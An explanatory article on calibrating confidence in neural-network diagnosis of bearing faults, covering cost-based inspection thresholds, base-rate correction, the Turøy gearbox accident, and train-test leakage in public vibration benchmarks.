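# Uncertainty-aware fault diagnosis with Bayesian and evidential deep learning: when a classifier's confidence can be relied on in safety-critical machinery

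## How a network diagnoses a machine, and what its confidence claims

Fault diagnosis for rotating machinery means using measurements from a running motor, pump or turbine, usually of vibration, to work out whether a part is damaged and which one. The part is very often a rolling-element bearing, the ring of balls or rollers that supports a turning shaft inside a fixed housing. *HUST bearing* (Nguyen and Hoang, 2023) cites statistics that attribute nearly half of the common faults in electric motors to bearings.

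Engineers have long searched vibration signals for frequencies that indicate faults. Researchers now also train neural networks on labelled recordings. Such a network takes in a short stretch of vibration and returns a condition, either "healthy" or a particular fault, along with a confidence, which is the probability the model gives to that condition. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis*, describe this pair as the field's standard output. They also point out that the confidence only summarises the classifier's own output and does not measure agreement with any outside physical quantity.

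Bayesian and evidential deep learning are two groups of methods for making a classifier's confidence more dependable. The most serious error in safety-critical machinery is a missed fault, where the model classifies a faulty machine as healthy, because high confidence in that result discourages anyone from checking again. A false alarm, where the model classifies a healthy machine as faulty, leads to at least an unnecessary inspection. Identifying the wrong fault is usually less serious than missing a fault, since someone still opens the machine.

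### Faults that strike on a schedule

In the usual arrangement a bearing's outer ring sits still in the housing, its inner ring turns with the shaft, and the balls roll between them in a cage that keeps them evenly spaced. Suppose a small pit forms in the track of one ring. Every ball that rolls over the pit produces a tiny impact, and the impact sets the connected machine parts ringing at high frequency, as *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts* (2023) describes. The ringing depends on the structure around the bearing. The rate at which the impacts repeat depends only on geometry and shaft speed:

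$$f_{\text{outer}}=\frac{n}{2}f_r\left(1-\frac{d}{D}\cos\alpha\right),\qquad f_{\text{inner}}=\frac{n}{2}f_r\left(1+\frac{d}{D}\cos\alpha\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of balls, $f_r$ the number of shaft turns per second, $d$ the ball diameter, $D$ the pitch diameter (the diameter of the circle through the ball centres), and $\alpha$ the contact angle (the tilt of the line along which a ball presses on the rings).

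Both formulas follow from rolling without slipping. A ball between a fixed ring and a moving one travels at about half the speed of the moving one, so the cage turns a little less than half as often as the shaft. In each turn of the cage, all $n$ balls pass any given spot on the outer ring, which gives the first formula. The inner ring turns faster than the cage, and the balls pass a spot on it at $n$ times the difference between their rotation rates, which gives the second. The two ball-pass rates add up to $n f_r$.

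A flaw on a ball behaves differently, because the ball spins and the flaw hits the inner ring and the outer ring once each per spin:

$$f_{\text{ball}}=\frac{D}{d}f_r\left[1-\left(\frac{d}{D}\cos\alpha\right)^2\right]$$

Nguyen and Hoang list this as the ball spin frequency. Many textbooks reserve that name for the spin rate itself, which is half as large, so it is worth checking which one a published table gives.

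*From Noise to Prognosis* (2026) lists the fault frequencies for the drive-end bearing of the most used test rig, at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, as multiples of the shaft speed: 5.415 for an inner-race fault, 3.585 for an outer-race fault and 4.714 for a ball fault. (A race is the track in each ring.) At 1,797 revolutions per minute the shaft turns 29.95 times a second, so an inner-race fault produces about 162 impacts a second, an outer-race fault 107 and a ball fault 141.

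The impacts also vary in strength. An inner-race flaw rotates with the shaft, moving in and out of the zone where the bearing carries its load, so its impacts strengthen and weaken once per turn. *Optimized Spectral Fault Receptive Fields for Diagnosis-Informed Prognosis* (2025) describes this as the shaft speed modulating the fault frequency. An outer-race flaw stays in one place, and how hard the balls hit it depends on its position, so faults with the same label can produce quite different signals. The experimenters at Case Western Reserve University therefore cut outer-race faults at three o'clock, six o'clock and twelve o'clock, according to the university's *Apparatus & Procedures*.

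### From the housing to a segment

To record an inner-race fault on that rig, the researcher uses a magnet to attach an accelerometer, a sensor that measures vibration as acceleration, to the motor housing above the bearing. The recorder stores 12,000 readings a second. A recording is too long to feed to a network whole, so the researcher cuts it into segments, and the classifier labels each one as a separate example. Chen and colleagues use segments of 1,024 readings and start a new one every 512, so neighbouring segments share half their readings. This overlap matters a great deal when dividing the data into training and test sets. *Evaluating Deep Learning Models for Fault Diagnosis of a Rotating Machinery* (Jalayer, Jalayer and colleagues, 2024) uses segments of 512 readings and starts a new one every 200.

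The amount of evidence in a segment depends on the sampling rate. At 12,000 readings a second, a segment of 1,024 readings lasts 85 milliseconds, which covers two and a half turns of the shaft and about fourteen inner-race impacts. Chen and colleagues use the same segment length for recordings from Paderborn University in Germany, made at 64,000 readings a second with the shaft turning at 1,500 revolutions per minute. Those segments last 16 milliseconds, during which the shaft completes less than half a turn and a fault can produce one or two impacts.

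Chen and colleagues subtract each segment's mean and divide by its standard deviation before passing it to the network. This stops the network from relying on the amplitude of a particular sensor's signal, but it also removes amplitude differences that carried information about the machine's condition.

A handful of public rigs supply most of the data in this literature, and their names recur throughout it:

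- Case Western Reserve: a 2-horsepower motor under loads of 0 to 3 horsepower, with faults that experimenters burned separately into the inner race, outer race and balls by electric discharge, as Case Western Reserve University's *Bearing Data Center* sets out.
- XJTU-SY: fifteen bearings that Xi'an Jiaotong University and the Changxing Sumyoung company ran until they failed, under three operating conditions (combinations of speed, load and surroundings), in the account of Lei, Han and colleagues (2019), in *XJTU-SY滚动轴承加速寿命试验数据集解读*.
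- Ottawa: in the set of Huang and Baddour (2018), in *Bearing vibration data collected under time-varying rotational speed conditions*, healthy bearings and bearings with inner-race or outer-race faults, whose speed changes during each ten-second recording. A second Ottawa set, from Sehri, Dumond and Bouchard (2023), in *University of Ottawa constant load and speed rolling-element bearing vibration*, holds speed constant and adds sound.
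- HUST: two unrelated sets under one abbreviation. Nguyen and Hoang's, from Hanoi, covers five bearing sizes with fine cuts 0.2 mm wide; the one from Huazhong University in Wuhan has nine health states, as *A Fault Diagnosis Method for Gas Turbine Rolling Bearings with Variable Speed* describes it.
- Paderborn: 6 healthy bearings, 12 with artificial damage and 14 with real damage from accelerated wear, by the count in Paderborn University's *Data Sets and Download*.

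Even a dataset's full name may not be enough to tell which task a paper attempted. *Robust bearing fault diagnosis for rotating machinery* describes an Ottawa variable-speed dataset with five health states, including ball and combined faults, whereas Huang and Baddour's article lists three.

### From scores to probabilities

Inside the network, layers of filters slide along the segment and respond to short patterns such as the onset of an impact. Further layers condense those responses into a list of features, and a last layer turns the features into one score per class, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then converts the scores $z_1,\dots,z_K$ for $K$ classes into probabilities:

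$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the inner-race segment gets scores of 4 for inner race, 2 for outer race, 1 for healthy and 0 for ball. The exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 65.7. Dividing each by the sum gives 83%, 11%, 4% and 2%. The network diagnoses an inner-race fault with 83% confidence.

The formula cannot give the answer "none of these", because every exponential is positive and the division makes the results add up to one for any input. Subtracting 10 from every score in the example leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the factor $e^{-10}$ cancels from top and bottom. The output depends only on the differences between scores, so it would not show if all four scores fell by the same amount on a strange input. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) note the same loss of one dimension in *CalArena*, a large comparison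 of ways to correct confidence after training.

If the accelerometer falls off the housing, the cable still delivers faint electrical noise, and dividing by the standard deviation scales that noise up until it is as strong as real vibration. The network still computes four scores, and the softmax converts them into probabilities that sum to 100% across three bearing faults and "healthy". An even split would be the closest the output could come to indicating that the input is unfamiliar, but ordinary training gives the network no reason to produce one for inputs unlike its training data. The same happens with a real fault of a new kind. Jalayer and colleagues observe that the model must assign it to a known class, and that "healthy" is possibly the worst choice.

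Ordinary training also raises a network's confidence on familiar data. It minimises a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. Raising that probability from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the penalty from 0.105 to 0.010, even though the label was already right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explained in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that a network that can classify nearly all its training examples correctly can keep reducing the penalty by becoming more confident. Their explanation concerned the image and document classifiers of the time.

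### What calibration promises

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Guo and colleagues write $\hat Y$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat P$ for the confidence, and define perfect calibration as

$$\Pr\left(\hat Y=Y\mid \hat P=p\right)=p\quad\text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

If a model is calibrated, 80% of the diagnoses it makes with 80% confidence should be right. Calibration is a property of groups of diagnoses, so no single diagnosis can confirm or refute it. It also holds only for a particular population of segments. A model calibrated on one test bench may not be calibrated on a pump in a paper mill, even if the model hasn't changed.

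The definition can hide missed faults in machinery because it pools all predictions made at a given confidence, whichever class the model chose. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to 100 segments, calling 50 of them faulty and 50 healthy. All 50 fault calls are correct, and so are 40 of the healthy calls. The model is right on 90 of the 100 segments, so it satisfies the definition at that confidence, but its healthy calls are right only 80% of the time and the other ten are missed faults. Berta and colleagues call this weaker property top-class calibration. Full calibration would rule this case out, because it requires the probability of every class to match how often that class occurs among segments with the same predicted probabilities.

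Accuracy is a separate property, the share of answers that are right. Ranking is whether wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones. It is commonly measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a study of forecasts by language models, explains this measure as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. The AUROC is how often the bet wins, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect order. Four invented classifiers, each given 100 segments, show how a classifier can do well on one property and poorly on another.

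| Classifier | Right answers | Confidence | Calibrated? | Ranking (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80% on every segment | yes | 0.5 |
| B | 80 | 99% when right, 95% when wrong | no | 1.0 |
| C | 80 | 90% on 50 segments (45 right), 70% on the other 50 (35 right) | yes | 0.66 |
| D | 95 | "healthy" at 95% on every segment, of which 5 are faulty | yes | 0.5 |

A's confidence matches its accuracy on average but does not help decide which diagnoses to double-check. B's does, since reviewing every diagnosis below 97% would catch all twenty errors, but every diagnosis it gives 95% confidence is wrong. C is closer to what is achievable. A calibrated classifier that makes mistakes cannot rank perfectly. Perfect ranking would give every wrong answer lower confidence than any correct one, and calibration would then require the wrong answers to have zero confidence, but the chosen class among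 $K$ always has at least $1/K$.

D has the best accuracy and perfect calibration, even in the full sense, but it misses every fault. In *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) object to accuracy because a model that always answers "healthy" scores well when most machines are healthy, and because accuracy counts a missed fault as no worse than a false alarm. They prefer a different kind of AUROC, which measures how often a segment with a given fault gets a higher score for that fault than a segment without it. A paper that reports "AUROC" may mean either kind.

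### Two sources of doubt

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or overlap in the signals, and more training data of the same kind would not remove it. For example, a worn sensor circuit can add enough noise to hide faint impacts. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limits in what the model has learned, and more or better data would reduce it. It arises, for example, when a bearing cage breaks in a plant whose training recordings contain only ring and ball faults.

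The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model and the data. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call it a modelling convention, and the Ottawa bearing shows why. Its inner-race faults produce 5.43 impacts per shaft turn and its outer-race faults 3.57. An inner-race fault at 17 turns a second therefore produces about 92 impacts a second, and an outer-race fault at 26 turns a second produces about 93. A model that gets only the impact rate from a short segment can't reliably separate the two faults, and more segments wouldn't help, so the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. Most of the overlap disappears if the model also receives the shaft speed, which the Ottawa rig records on a second channel. Noise can also add to both kinds of uncertainty, because hiss much louder than anything in the training set hides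 the impacts and is unfamiliar to the model.

A single softmax output does not separate these sources of uncertainty. An even split between two faults may mean that their signals overlap or that the network has no relevant training data. Several methods try to distinguish these cases. A Bayesian neural network holds a probability distribution for each weight instead of a fixed value, so repeated passes over the same segment give different predictions. Monte Carlo dropout gets different predictions from one ordinary network by switching off randomly chosen units on each pass. A deep ensemble uses the disagreement among several separately trained networks to measure uncertainty. An evidential network needs only one pass. It outputs an amount of evidence for each class, which defines a distribution over the class probabilities. In principle, a low evidence total can then indicate uncertainty,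 whereas a softmax discards the total when it normalizes its outputs.

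## What a missed fault costs, and how exact the confidence must be

### The gearbox failure near Turøy

On 29 April 2016 an Airbus EC 225 LP Super Puma helicopter carrying oil workers from a North Sea platform to Bergen lost its main rotor in level flight. It crashed on a small island near Turøy, Norway, and all 13 people on board died. According to Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on the Air Accident near Turøy* (2018), a planet gear in the main gearbox had broken from fatigue. The crack started at a tiny pit in the outer race of the gear's bearing and grew below the surface until it split the gear.

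The operator used no neural network to monitor this gearbox and relied on vibration monitoring and on magnetic plugs in the oil. The plugs collect steel particles that flake off a damaged bearing and can set off a cockpit warning. Neither method gave any warning. Technicians checked the plugs by eye six times in the 260 flight hours after the gearbox was installed in the helicopter, the last time about 15 flight hours before the crash, and found nothing. The vibration records show no abnormal trend either.

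The clean checks were weaker evidence than they seemed. The race had shed 28 square millimetres of surface before the final break-up, but the maintenance rules allowed up to 50 square millimetres of accumulated debris before the gearbox had to be removed. A manufacturer's test, begun after a similar accident off Scotland in 2009, had put the plugs' detection efficiency at 12%. That figure is for debris, but if a check caught 12% of faults, a clean result would lower a fault probability of 1% only to 0.88%.

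A neural network using the same sensors might not have helped. The investigators doubted that even a NASA research technique for planet-gear bearings would have found this crack. If a signal holds no trace of a fault, even a perfectly calibrated model can only return the base rate, the share of such machines that are faulty.

Monitoring can also give a warning too late. In 2023 a freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated. Railways place detectors along the track to catch hot bearings in time for the crew to stop. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's summary, *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio*, this crew got no such warning until the train passed the detector in East Palestine. The fire that followed led to the deliberate venting and burning of vinyl chloride from five tank cars.

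### When an inspection is worth its price

Suppose an inspection costs $C_I$ and always prevents the failure, and an unnoticed fault always leads to a failure that costs $C_F$. If the probability of a fault is $p$, running on costs $pC_F$ on average. Inspecting costs $C_I$ whether or not the machine turns out to be faulty. Inspection is therefore the cheaper choice when

$$p>\frac{C_I}{C_F}.$$

If an inspection costs $20,000 and a failure costs $2,000,000, inspection is worthwhile when the probability of a fault exceeds 1%. Suppose a model assigns a fault probability of 0.5% to each machine in a group where 4% are faulty. The expected loss from leaving a machine running then appears to be $10,000, which is less than the cost of an inspection, so the operator doesn't inspect. The actual expected loss is $80,000 per machine. Among 100 such machines, four fail at a total cost of $8 million,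 whereas inspecting all of them would have cost $2 million.

Many papers write the threshold in another form. *From Data to Decision* (2025), which deals with failures in optical networks, divides the cost of a false alarm by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a missed fault:

$$\tau^*=\frac{C_{\text{FP}}}{C_{\text{FP}}+C_{\text{FN}}}$$

The two formulas agree if $C_{\text{FN}}$ is the cost of a failure minus the cost of an inspection, here $1,980,000. Using the full $2,000,000 changes the threshold only from 1% to 0.99%. But if an inspection costs half as much as a failure, the same mistake gives 33% instead of 50%. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, warned about this kind of mistake and advised measuring every cost from one fixed baseline.

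The simple rule also assumes that an inspection finds every fault. An inspection that finds only half of them prevents only half the losses, which doubles the threshold to 2%. The threshold also doubles if only half the faults would cause a failure before the next planned stop. A weak inspection can therefore cost more than it saves even when the machine is quite likely to be faulty, and the operator then needs a better inspection or a replacement part.

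### The probability that decides

In this example, a "healthy" diagnosis justifies keeping the machine running only if its confidence is above 99%. A confidence of 96% leaves a 4% chance of a fault, four times the 1% limit. That limit applies to the combined probability of all the fault classes. "Healthy" can be the most probable class at 45% even when inner-race and outer-race faults have a combined probability of 55%.

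Most studies report the confidence of the winning class, whichever class that is. *An Uncertainty-Informed Framework for Trustworthy Fault Diagnosis in Safety-Critical Applications* (Zhou, Droguett and colleagues, 2021) presents a Bayesian network that passes doubtful bearing signals to an expert. To count as confident, a prediction needs a high mean probability and a small uncertainty. A "healthy" prediction with a mean probability of 96% could meet both requirements. The framework was an early attempt to make a classifier withhold a diagnosis, but it did not weigh a small fault probability against the consequences of missing the fault.

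Averaging errors over all predictions can hide the ones that matter here. If a model reports a 60% fault probability when the true figure is 90%, it is off by 30 percentage points, but the operator inspects the machine either way. Reporting 0.5% when the true figure is 4% is an error of only 3.5 points, but it leads the operator to skip an inspection and costs $60,000 per machine. An engineer who wants to act at 1% therefore needs to know how often machines are faulty when the model gives them 0.5%, 1% or 2%.

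Checking such small numbers takes many machines. If the true fault frequency is 1%, 100 independent cases will include no faults more than a third of the time. Ruling out a frequency of 1% at the usual 95% level takes about 300 cases without a fault. The Paderborn dataset yields many thousands of segments, but they come from only 32 bearings. Segments from the same bearing are far from independent, so they can't substitute for 300 bearings.

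### Correcting for how rare faults are

A classifier learns how common each class is as well as what each class looks like, so its probabilities depend on the mix of machines in the training data. Most machines in service are healthy, but public datasets such as Paderborn's often hold more damaged bearings than healthy ones. Researchers also often balance the classes so that the network doesn't neglect a rare one.

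Take a two-class model that trained on equal numbers of healthy and faulty segments, and suppose it gives a segment a 90% probability of fault. Assume that this is correct for the balanced data. The odds are then 9 to 1, and since the classes were equally common, the odds come entirely from the signal: a signal like this one is nine times as frequent among faulty machines as among healthy ones. Bayes' rule multiplies that ratio by the odds of a fault before anyone looked at the signal. If one machine in 1,000 is faulty, those odds are 1 to 999, so

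$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=9\times\frac{1}{999},\qquad p'=\frac{9}{1008}\approx0.9\%.$$

Counting the machines gives the same answer. Among 100,000 machines, 100 are faulty and 99,900 are healthy. Suppose the signal appears in 9% of the faulty machines and 1% of the healthy ones. It then appears in 9 faulty machines and 999 healthy ones, so about 0.9% of the machines with the signal (9 of 1,008) are faulty.

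For a model that trained with a share $\pi$ of faulty examples and works where the share is $\pi'$, the general correction is

$$p'=\frac{p\,\dfrac{\pi'}{\pi}}{p\,\dfrac{\pi'}{\pi}+(1-p)\,\dfrac{1-\pi'}{1-\pi}}.$$

With more classes, one multiplies each class probability by the ratio of its new share to its old share, then rescales the results to add up to one. The earlier softmax example gave an inner-race fault 83% and "healthy" 4%. If the network was trained on four equally common classes but is used where one machine in 1,000 has a fault, with the three bearing faults equally likely, the probability of any fault falls from 96% to about 0.8%.

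The result depends heavily on the base rate, as the next table shows for the balanced two-class model. The table's last column gives the model output at which an inspection becomes worthwhile if the threshold in service is 1%.

| Faulty machines in service | True fault probability when the model gives 90% | Model output at which to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 50% | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.3% | 50% |
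| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09% | 99% |

The usual cut-off of 50% is right in only one of these rows, and by coincidence.

These figures are for a single segment. A second, independent segment with the same ratio of 9 would raise the odds to 81 to 999, a fault probability of 7.5%. But successive segments from one machine share its peculiarities, so multiplying their ratios as if they were independent soon overstates the evidence.

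The correction is only as good as the probability that goes into it. It shifts the logarithm of the odds by a constant. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out for medical classifiers that an error in the log-odds therefore stays the same size when the base rate changes, while the error in the probability may grow or shrink. If the balanced model gives 99.9% where 99% would be right, the error matters little on a test bench. But when one machine in 1,000 is faulty, the corrected probability is 50% when it should be 9%. The costly mistake in the inspection example, 0.5% in place of 4%, occurs when the balanced model gives 83% where 98% is right. Both 83% and 98% lead to a diagnosis of a fault, so accuracy on the benchmark would not reveal the error.

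Elkan's proof of the correction assumes that the proportions of healthy and faulty machines change but the signals each class produces do not. A worn bearing in a factory may not produce the same signals as an artificial fault on a quiet rig. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) adds that the correction does not account for errors in the original model.

How the training data are balanced can also affect how accurate a classifier's probabilities are. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) compared several balancing methods using tree-based models on five datasets, none of them from machinery. On a dataset with plenty of examples, discarding cases of the common class until both classes were the same size raised the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies from 2.2 to 12.3 percentage points. On a dataset with 70 common cases for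 every rare one, the gap rose from 0.8 to 39.5 points, though mainly because only about 50 training examples remained. The same method had the best average F1, a score that combines the share of rare cases found with the share of alarms that are right, so a team choosing by F1 would have picked the model with the least accurate probabilities.

Liu also tried the base-rate formula after SMOTE, a method that creates extra examples of the rare class by interpolating between real ones. The formula did not reduce the gap, which was 9.0 points before and 9.6 after. Liu suggests this is probably because interpolation changes what the rare class looks like as well as how common it is. Recalibration after training, which refits the probabilities on held-out data, did work in that experiment, but the held-out data must have the right mix of classes. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated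 Deep Networks* (2026) notes that such methods do not by themselves adapt to a new base rate.

Leaving the training data in their natural proportions avoids the correction but can understate the risk of a fault. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) cites Wallace and Dahabreh's finding that classifiers trained on unequal classes give the rare class too little probability, even when their overall calibration looks good. When the rare class is a fault, this error makes it more likely that the machine will be kept running with the fault.

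### What false alarms cost

A rule that calls for inspection at a 1% probability of a fault sends technicians to many healthy machines. Of the machines exactly at the threshold, 99 in 100 are healthy, and inspecting all 100 costs $2 million to prevent one $2 million failure. This is deliberate, but technicians still get warnings that are nearly always wrong. If they come to ignore half the warnings, the system prevents only half the failures it could, and lowering the threshold may make this worse by adding to the warnings they ignore.

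Wang, Li and Shi (2026), in *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets*, compared the costs of several detectors that learned from one bearing's run to failure and then monitored another bearing. One detector also trained on the second bearing's healthy recordings, with a penalty for calling them faulty. It found 71% of the faulty segments, and 99.97% of its alarms were right. An otherwise identical detector without the penalty found 74%, and 92% of its alarms were right. Their F1 scores were almost the same, at 0.83 and 0.82, but Wang and colleagues calculated that the detector with the penalty costs less if a false alarm costs more than about half as much as a missed faulty segment.

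At the costs used here, where a false alarm costs about a hundredth as much as a missed fault, the detector that raises more false alarms ranks higher under their formula. But about two thirds of their test segments were faulty. The published figures imply that this detector raised an alarm on roughly 13% of healthy segments, against 0.04% for the detector with the penalty. If those rates held where one segment in 1,000 is faulty, it would raise about 134 false alarms for every faulty segment. Together with the faults it misses, these would cost about 1.6 times as much as a missed fault, so the operator would do better with no detector. For the detector with the penalty, the figure would be about 0.3 times. This calculation counts the cost of every false alarm separately, which exaggerates the difference, since one inspection can settle several consecutive alarms. Wang and colleagues caution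 that real costs depend on when the first alarm comes and on whether repeated alarms add to the cost.

Taking a machine apart can also damage it. A fitter may let dirt into a bearing or put a seal back crooked. If dismantling causes a failure with probability $h$, the average cost of an inspection rises to $C_I+hC_F$, and the rule becomes

$$p>\frac{C_I}{C_F}+h.$$

If one dismantling in 200 does harm, the threshold in the example rises from 1% to 1.5%. Opening a machine whose fault probability is below $h$ is never worthwhile, however cheap the labour. This favours starting with a less invasive check, such as a longer vibration recording, an oil sample or having a person look at the signal.

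The Turøy gearbox illustrates how hard $h$ is to measure. It fell off a truck in 2015, and the manufacturer took it apart, repaired it and approved it for flight. Accident Investigation Board Norway found no physical evidence linking the fall to the crack, although the European regulator and the manufacturer thought the shock might have contributed. The investigators thought debris caught in the bearing had probably started the damage, but they reviewed each occasion when maintenance could have let debris in and judged it unlikely to have done so.

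### When nobody can price the failure

Rough cost estimates are often enough to decide whether to inspect a machine. If a failure might cost anything from $500,000 to $20 million and an inspection costs $20,000, the threshold for inspecting lies between 0.1% and 4%. A machine with a fault probability of 10% needs an inspection at either end of that range, and one at 0.01% does not. The operator needs more precise cost estimates only for machines with fault probabilities between 0.1% and 4%.

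The formula stops being useful when people can't agree on a monetary value for the lives at risk, or when the failure is so rare that nobody knows its base rate. Both were true of the Super Puma. In its safety analysis, the manufacturer had rated a broken planet gear as possibly catastrophic but "extremely improbable", and concluded that it needed no robust preventive measures. The investigators disagreed because similar gearboxes had already failed in service. A base rate that is far too low also distorts the correction formula, and can push even a strong warning below the threshold.

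In such cases engineers inspect at fixed intervals and retire parts at a fixed age, rather than relying on a probability for each machine. After the accident, the interval between checks of the magnetic plugs dropped from 50 flight hours to 10, and the service life of the planet gears eventually fell from 4,400 flight hours to 1,100. The investigators pointed out that the more frequent checks used the same detection system in the same way.

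They thought it might be impossible to design a warning system that detects such a crack early enough. They therefore recommended that future gearboxes be designed so that no failure of an internal part can lead to a catastrophe. If one part breaks, another has to carry the load until someone finds the damage.

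## Splitting the recordings so that the test is fair

An operator who acts on a fault probability needs evidence that the probability is reliable for machines that weren't in the training data. Many published tests don't provide this evidence because they split the recordings by segment rather than by bearing, so the same bearing appears in both the training set and the test set. This is one form of leakage, a link between training and test data that helps the model classify the test data correctly but won't exist in service.

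The link helps because a bearing's vibration also depends on things unrelated to damage, such as how tightly the bearing fits or how its housing resonates. In most benchmarks, each bearing also has the same label in every recording. A network can therefore predict the label by recognising the bearing, without having learned what the fault looks like.

Vieira and colleagues built an artificial example in which they could calculate the highest accuracy possible from the fault features alone. It has 48 bearings, half of them faulty, with three features that respond to the fault and 48 others that each mark one bearing. The average of the three fault features is 0 for a healthy bearing and 1.5 for a faulty one, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{3}\approx0.58$. The best dividing line, at 0.75, lies 1.3 standard deviations from either average, so no classifier using only these features can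 be right more than 90.3% of the time. Logistic regression exceeded that limit on fresh samples from the training bearings. On new bearings, it did worse than a small decision tree once the training set held four or more bearings, so an engineer who relied on the test with samples from the training bearings would have picked the wrong model.

A leaky test also makes the network's confidence look more reliable than it is. Training pushes confidence on familiar data towards 100%, and accuracy on a leaky test is also close to 100%, so the two match. On new bearings, accuracy might fall to 60% while confidence stays at 95%, and the leaky test would not reveal the gap.

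### Segments that share readings

Overlapping segments cause the most direct leak between training and test data. *Reliable and Intelligent Fault Diagnosis with Evidential VGG Neural Networks*, by Zhou, Chen and colleagues, trained an evidential network on segments of 784 readings, each sharing 684 (87%) with the next. It took 1,000 segments per class and drew 70% of them at random for training, so a test segment could share most of its readings with a training segment.

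A new segment starts every 100 readings, so each one overlaps the seven before it and the seven after it. A test segment shares no readings with the training set only if all 14 of those neighbours are also in the test set. The chance of that is about $0.3^{14}$, or one in 20 million. On average, more than 99.9% of the readings in a test segment also occur in some training segment. The network's accuracy of over 99% on clean Case Western data therefore comes from testing it on signals it had almost entirely trained on. A run of 1,000 such segments covers only 100,684 readings, about 8.4 seconds of vibration, which would make 128 segments without overlap.

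Jalayer and colleagues compared dropout, Bayesian and ensemble networks using segments of 512 readings, each starting 200 readings after the previous one. Neighbouring segments share 312 readings, or 61%, and each segment overlaps two on either side. The researchers drew 70% of the segments at random for training, so about 99% of test segments from the classes in training overlap a training segment, and on average 84% of their readings occur in the training set. The fault classes held out entirely as "unknown" don't have this overlap. But the network is probably more confident about test segments from the classes it trained on than it would be about the same faults in new bearings, which makes the unknown faults look easier to pick out.

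In *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning*, Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues (2026) tested the same network on the same bearing data with different splits. Accuracy was 99.9% when they shuffled heavily overlapping segments, but far lower and unstable when they kept whole stretches of the recording together. Their classes were stages in one bearing's run to failure, defined by elapsed time rather than measured damage, so some of the lower accuracy may come from the labels.

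### One bearing in several recordings

Removing the overlap still leaves a leak between the training and test sets. Paderborn University recorded each bearing 20 times under each of four operating conditions, and Case Western Reserve University reinstalled its damaged bearings in the motor and recorded each one at several loads. Splitting the data by recording or by load can therefore still put the same bearings in both sets.

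Earlier comparisons of splits had a weakness. Setting bearings aside for the test also leaves fewer to train on, and that alone could lower the score. Vieira and colleagues therefore kept each trained network fixed and changed only the test segments. They scored it by their preferred AUROC, which compares the scores of segments with and without a given fault, and averaged the result over the fault types. These are the results with the raw signal as input:

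| Source of the test segments | Ottawa (constant speed) | Paderborn | Case Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| New bearings | 87.3% | 54.3% | 63.2% |
| New bearings mixed with training bearings at a later stage of damage | 90.2% | – | – |
| Training bearings, new operating condition | – | 86.9% | 100% |
| Training bearings, same condition, another recording | – | 98.6% | – |
| The unused end of the training recordings | 99.9% | 98.6% | 100% |

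On the Case Western rig, testing one network at a new load was as easy as testing it on the end of a recording it had trained on. The network had trained on three recordings at a single load, one for each fault type, all with damage 0.007 inches across. On the same bearings at the other three loads, its AUROC was 100% for every fault, where 50% is chance. On other bearings, it fell to 94.8% for inner-race faults, 53.9% for outer-race faults and 78.7% for ball faults.

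The drop isn't purely the effect of a new bearing, because there were only three recordings to learn from and the other bearings also had larger damage. To find a cause, Vieira and colleagues examined the features inside the network that counted most towards each fault. These features had similar values whenever the same bearing was running, whatever the load, but for inner-race and outer-race faults they were inconsistent in other bearings with the same fault. The study's scores measure ranking, so they don't show how overconfident the networks became.

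Splits like these are still common. Of the 18 papers from 2025 that Vieira and colleagues examined, eight split the data at random, nine split it by operating condition, and one gave no details. Most reported results above 98%. *Impact of Data Leakage in Vibration Signals Used for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2024) found differences in accuracy of more than 40% between splits, and judged that only six of 55 earlier works on the Paderborn data had dealt with the problem properly.

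A more recent uncertainty study, *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (Leyva-Vazquez, Rumbaut Rangel and colleagues, 2026), only partly corrects how it splits the data. It reports that an earlier version of the work shuffled overlapping segments. The new version holds out a whole load, but the Case Western bearings are the same at every load, so the test bearings also appear in training. Accuracy was 100% on three of the four loads and 92% on the other. *When Labels Are Scarce* (2026) describes its own Case Western splits more precisely, as tests of changed operating conditions and not of independent bearings.

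### How well models do on new bearings

For their main results, Vieira and colleagues split four datasets by bearing. They tuned the models on a few splits and averaged the scores over 100 others. Their convolutional neural network had a wide first filter and was the best of five designs they tried on the Ottawa data. Its input was the raw signal, the frequency spectrum, or the envelope spectrum, which shows how often the bursts of vibration repeat. They also trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on hand-made features such as the strength of the vibration at the known fault frequencies.

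Each model gave a separate yes-or-no score for every fault type, so it could identify two faults at once. A bearing counted as healthy if no score was high enough. The table gives the average AUROC, using the network's best input in each case.

| Dataset | Bearings | Training and test bearings | Network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa (constant speed) | 20 | 3 and 2 per fault type | 93.1% | 85.6% |
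| Paderborn (healthy or real damage) | 17 | 4 and 2 per class; 3 and 2 for outer-race faults | 79.6% | 69.8% |
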